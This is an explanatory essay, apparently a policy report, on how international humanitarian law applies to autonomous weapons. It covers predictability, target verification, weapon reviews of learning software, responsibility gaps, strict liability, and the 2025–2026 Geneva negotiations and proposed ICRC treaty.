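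The ICRC probably does not mean this. It says elsewhere that an attack is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to set off strikes, and that users must be able to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Those phrases allow for small risks, but neither the ICRC nor its opponents say how small, so the commander has to decide whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable.

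The ICRC is stricter about swarms whose members influence each other, and doubts that a commander can reasonably anticipate their effects from a probability distribution. But a distribution can be very informative. Suppose a swarm makes one wrong strike in 95 percent of its trials and 30 in the other 5 percent. A commander who saw only the average, 2.45, would miss the danger, but the whole distribution would show that about one mission in 20 leads to 30 wrong strikes, provided the trials resembled the battle.

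Neither test protects anyone from a failure nobody has thought of, because the commander cannot list it among the possible strikes or give it a probability. Only limits on how the system is used help with such failures.

### Checks after launch

Sari thinks the ICRC is wrong about the timing. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether that kind of target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed in the other checks. The Harpy's operator can do the third task before launch, by deciding that enemy air-defence radars are military targets. The munition does at least part of the other three in flight.

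Sari ties the duty to a particular object, so the operator can't complete it at launch, even by thinking carefully about possible strikes. The Yugoslav tribunal's judges took a similar approach in the case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. They looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces were at the places under fire, and found none.

Sari argues that this leaves the ICRC with two options. The first is to hold that only people may make legal assessments and that nobody can complete them before launch, which would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states don't. The second is to accept that a machine may carry out part of the assessment. Sari prefers this option, and points out that Article 57 specifies who must verify a target but not what tools they may use.

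The same problem affects proportionality, since nobody can weigh the harm around a target that the weapon has not yet found. Sari describes three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon can send what it sees to a person, who decides. This slows the attack.
- The weapon can make the judgement itself. Sari considers today's AI incapable of this.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This makes it less useful.

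All three require the weapon to detect civilians, and a munition that senses only radar signals can't detect a hospital. Its user has to keep it away from civilians from the start, as the ICRC wants. The two theories therefore lead to much the same practice for simple weapons like this. They differ more for a weapon with a camera and a radio link, which could carry out some checks after launch.

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

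Article 36 of the protocol requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to check whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they must be able to predict what it will do.

The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Repeating the review was manageable when an upgrade meant a new engine or warhead every few years, but it is much harder when engineers retrain the software every few weeks.

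If a weapon keeps learning after launch, reviewers can't examine the version that will fire, but they could approve limits on what it may learn. For example, they might let it adjust to dust or fading light but not add a type of target or lower the confidence it needs to strike. Sari considers a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from learned features. He argues that if such a weapon changed those features or its required confidence by itself, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying a person's legal classification or making a new one.

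A simpler solution is to keep the software fixed in the field and have reviewers check each retrained version before anyone uses it, although the approved version may then always lag behind the enemy's latest decoys.

A December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS addressed both problems. It said states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, and should review changes that significantly affect how it selects targets. The group had settled neither issue when it finished its work in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held days later. France listed both among the subjects missing from the final report. The United States said the group had needed more time to work out when and how states should review modified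 systems.

### If nobody could have known

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. He thought the makers and operators of machines that learn from experience gradually lose that ability. Society would then have to stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

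In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible. Its programmers could not control what it learned, and may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. Its commander did not order the attack and could not predict it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because in a just war somebody must be answerable for each death.

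Sparrow was writing about whom to blame when a machine acts for reasons of its own, which today's munitions don't do. But if software mistakes a refugee truck for a military one in a way that no test revealed, it may be just as hard to find someone to blame.

The usual reply is that the commander is to blame for launching a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict. A driver who shuts his eyes on a busy street is reckless even if he doesn't know whom he will hit, because he knows that he can't see. In the same way, an officer who launches a weapon near civilians, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour, is taking a reckless risk.

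This reply works for some kinds of ignorance but not all. An officer who knows a weapon's error rate and uses the weapon on a busy road has chosen to take that risk. Moving the weapon to a new front without testing it there is reckless if there are civilians nearby. But if engineers tested it thoroughly, the commander kept to tight limits, and it still failed in a way no reasonable person would have looked for, it would be unfair to call anyone reckless. The gap exists in that case, but it is much smaller than Sparrow's argument suggests and resembles what happens when an ordinary missile fails because of a defect nobody could have found.

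The gap in criminal law is wider. The judges in Galić's case held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But the statute of the International Criminal Court requires that an attacker know the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, and in 2009 judges at the court interpreted its general rule on intent as excluding recklessness. An officer who knew only that a weapon might go badly wrong could therefore avoid conviction there. Responsibility may also be spread among a developer, a tester, a reviewer and a commander who each made a small mistake.

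### What a state owes

A state can be responsible even if none of its officers is guilty of a crime. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a war is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation, where appropriate, if it breaks the rules. The experts' December 2025 draft applies the same idea to autonomous weapons. It says responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and requires states to investigate possible violations of the law.

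But someone still has to show that the state broke a rule. If its forces did everything feasible, the strike was a lawful mistake, and the victims' families have no claim under the law of war. State responsibility therefore closes the gap only when the fault lies with an institution, such as an army that rushed its tests.

Strict liability would help because it makes whoever causes damage pay for it, even if no one was at fault. States already accept this rule for damage that space objects cause on the ground. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris, and the Soviet Union later paid 3 million Canadian dollars. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should also have to pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons. A family would then need to show only whose weapon hit their truck. States would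 also have a financial reason to look for failures before using a weapon. The December 2025 draft contains no strict liability rule.

None of this works against groups that no state controls. The UN human rights office has warned that unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

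### The talks in Geneva

The group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, said the report had been "significantly watered down". It said that Russia, the United States and some other countries had insisted on changing provisions that had wide support. The final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons.

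The text still covers foresight without these words. The December 2025 draft, which also did not use "predictability" or "reliability", prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said after the final session that the agreed measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This may be a weaker requirement, because a commander can understand that a swarm sometimes behaves strangely without being able to predict when. Losing traceability could also matter after a wrong strike, when investigators need to find out what the software did and who approved it.

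The United Nations transcript shows how far apart the governments still were that month:

- Russia saw no convincing reason for new bans or restrictions. It said existing law already covers these weapons, that they could have big advantages for complying with it, and that each state should decide how to keep control of its own.
- The United States wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with smaller groups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges of national practice. It did not ask for a binding treaty.
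- Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted to start negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days if they would only repeat old discussions.

China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted more deliberation and warned against rules that would hold back legitimate research.

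According to Human Rights Watch, 76 countries now support negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so even a small minority can block a decision.

Under the two-year mandate that the Review Conference agreed in November, the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC pointed out that in October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported a call for negotiations.

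### The rules the ICRC wants

The treaty that the ICRC proposes would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning any whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain because of their design or the way an army uses them. It would also ban those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of strikes they make. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off where feasible, and otherwise they would have to destroy or disable themselves.

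The ban on unpredictable weapons is the hardest of these rules to define. The ICRC names weapons that use machine learning as likely examples. A broad reading would cover almost any modern system that recognises targets from images, even one with fixed software and years of good test results, while a narrow reading might cover only weapons that keep learning after launch, which no army is known to need. A treaty could avoid both problems by requiring developers to predict a weapon's error rate for stated conditions, and banning its use in any conditions where independent tests did not confirm the prediction. States would still have to agree on who runs the tests and what error rate to accept.

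The ICRC argues that bans work best before armies depend on a weapon, and gives the example of blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had used them widely. Autonomous weapons are already in use, which makes them more like landmines. The countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines negotiated their 1997 treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This took about a year, but the United States and Russia never joined the treaty.
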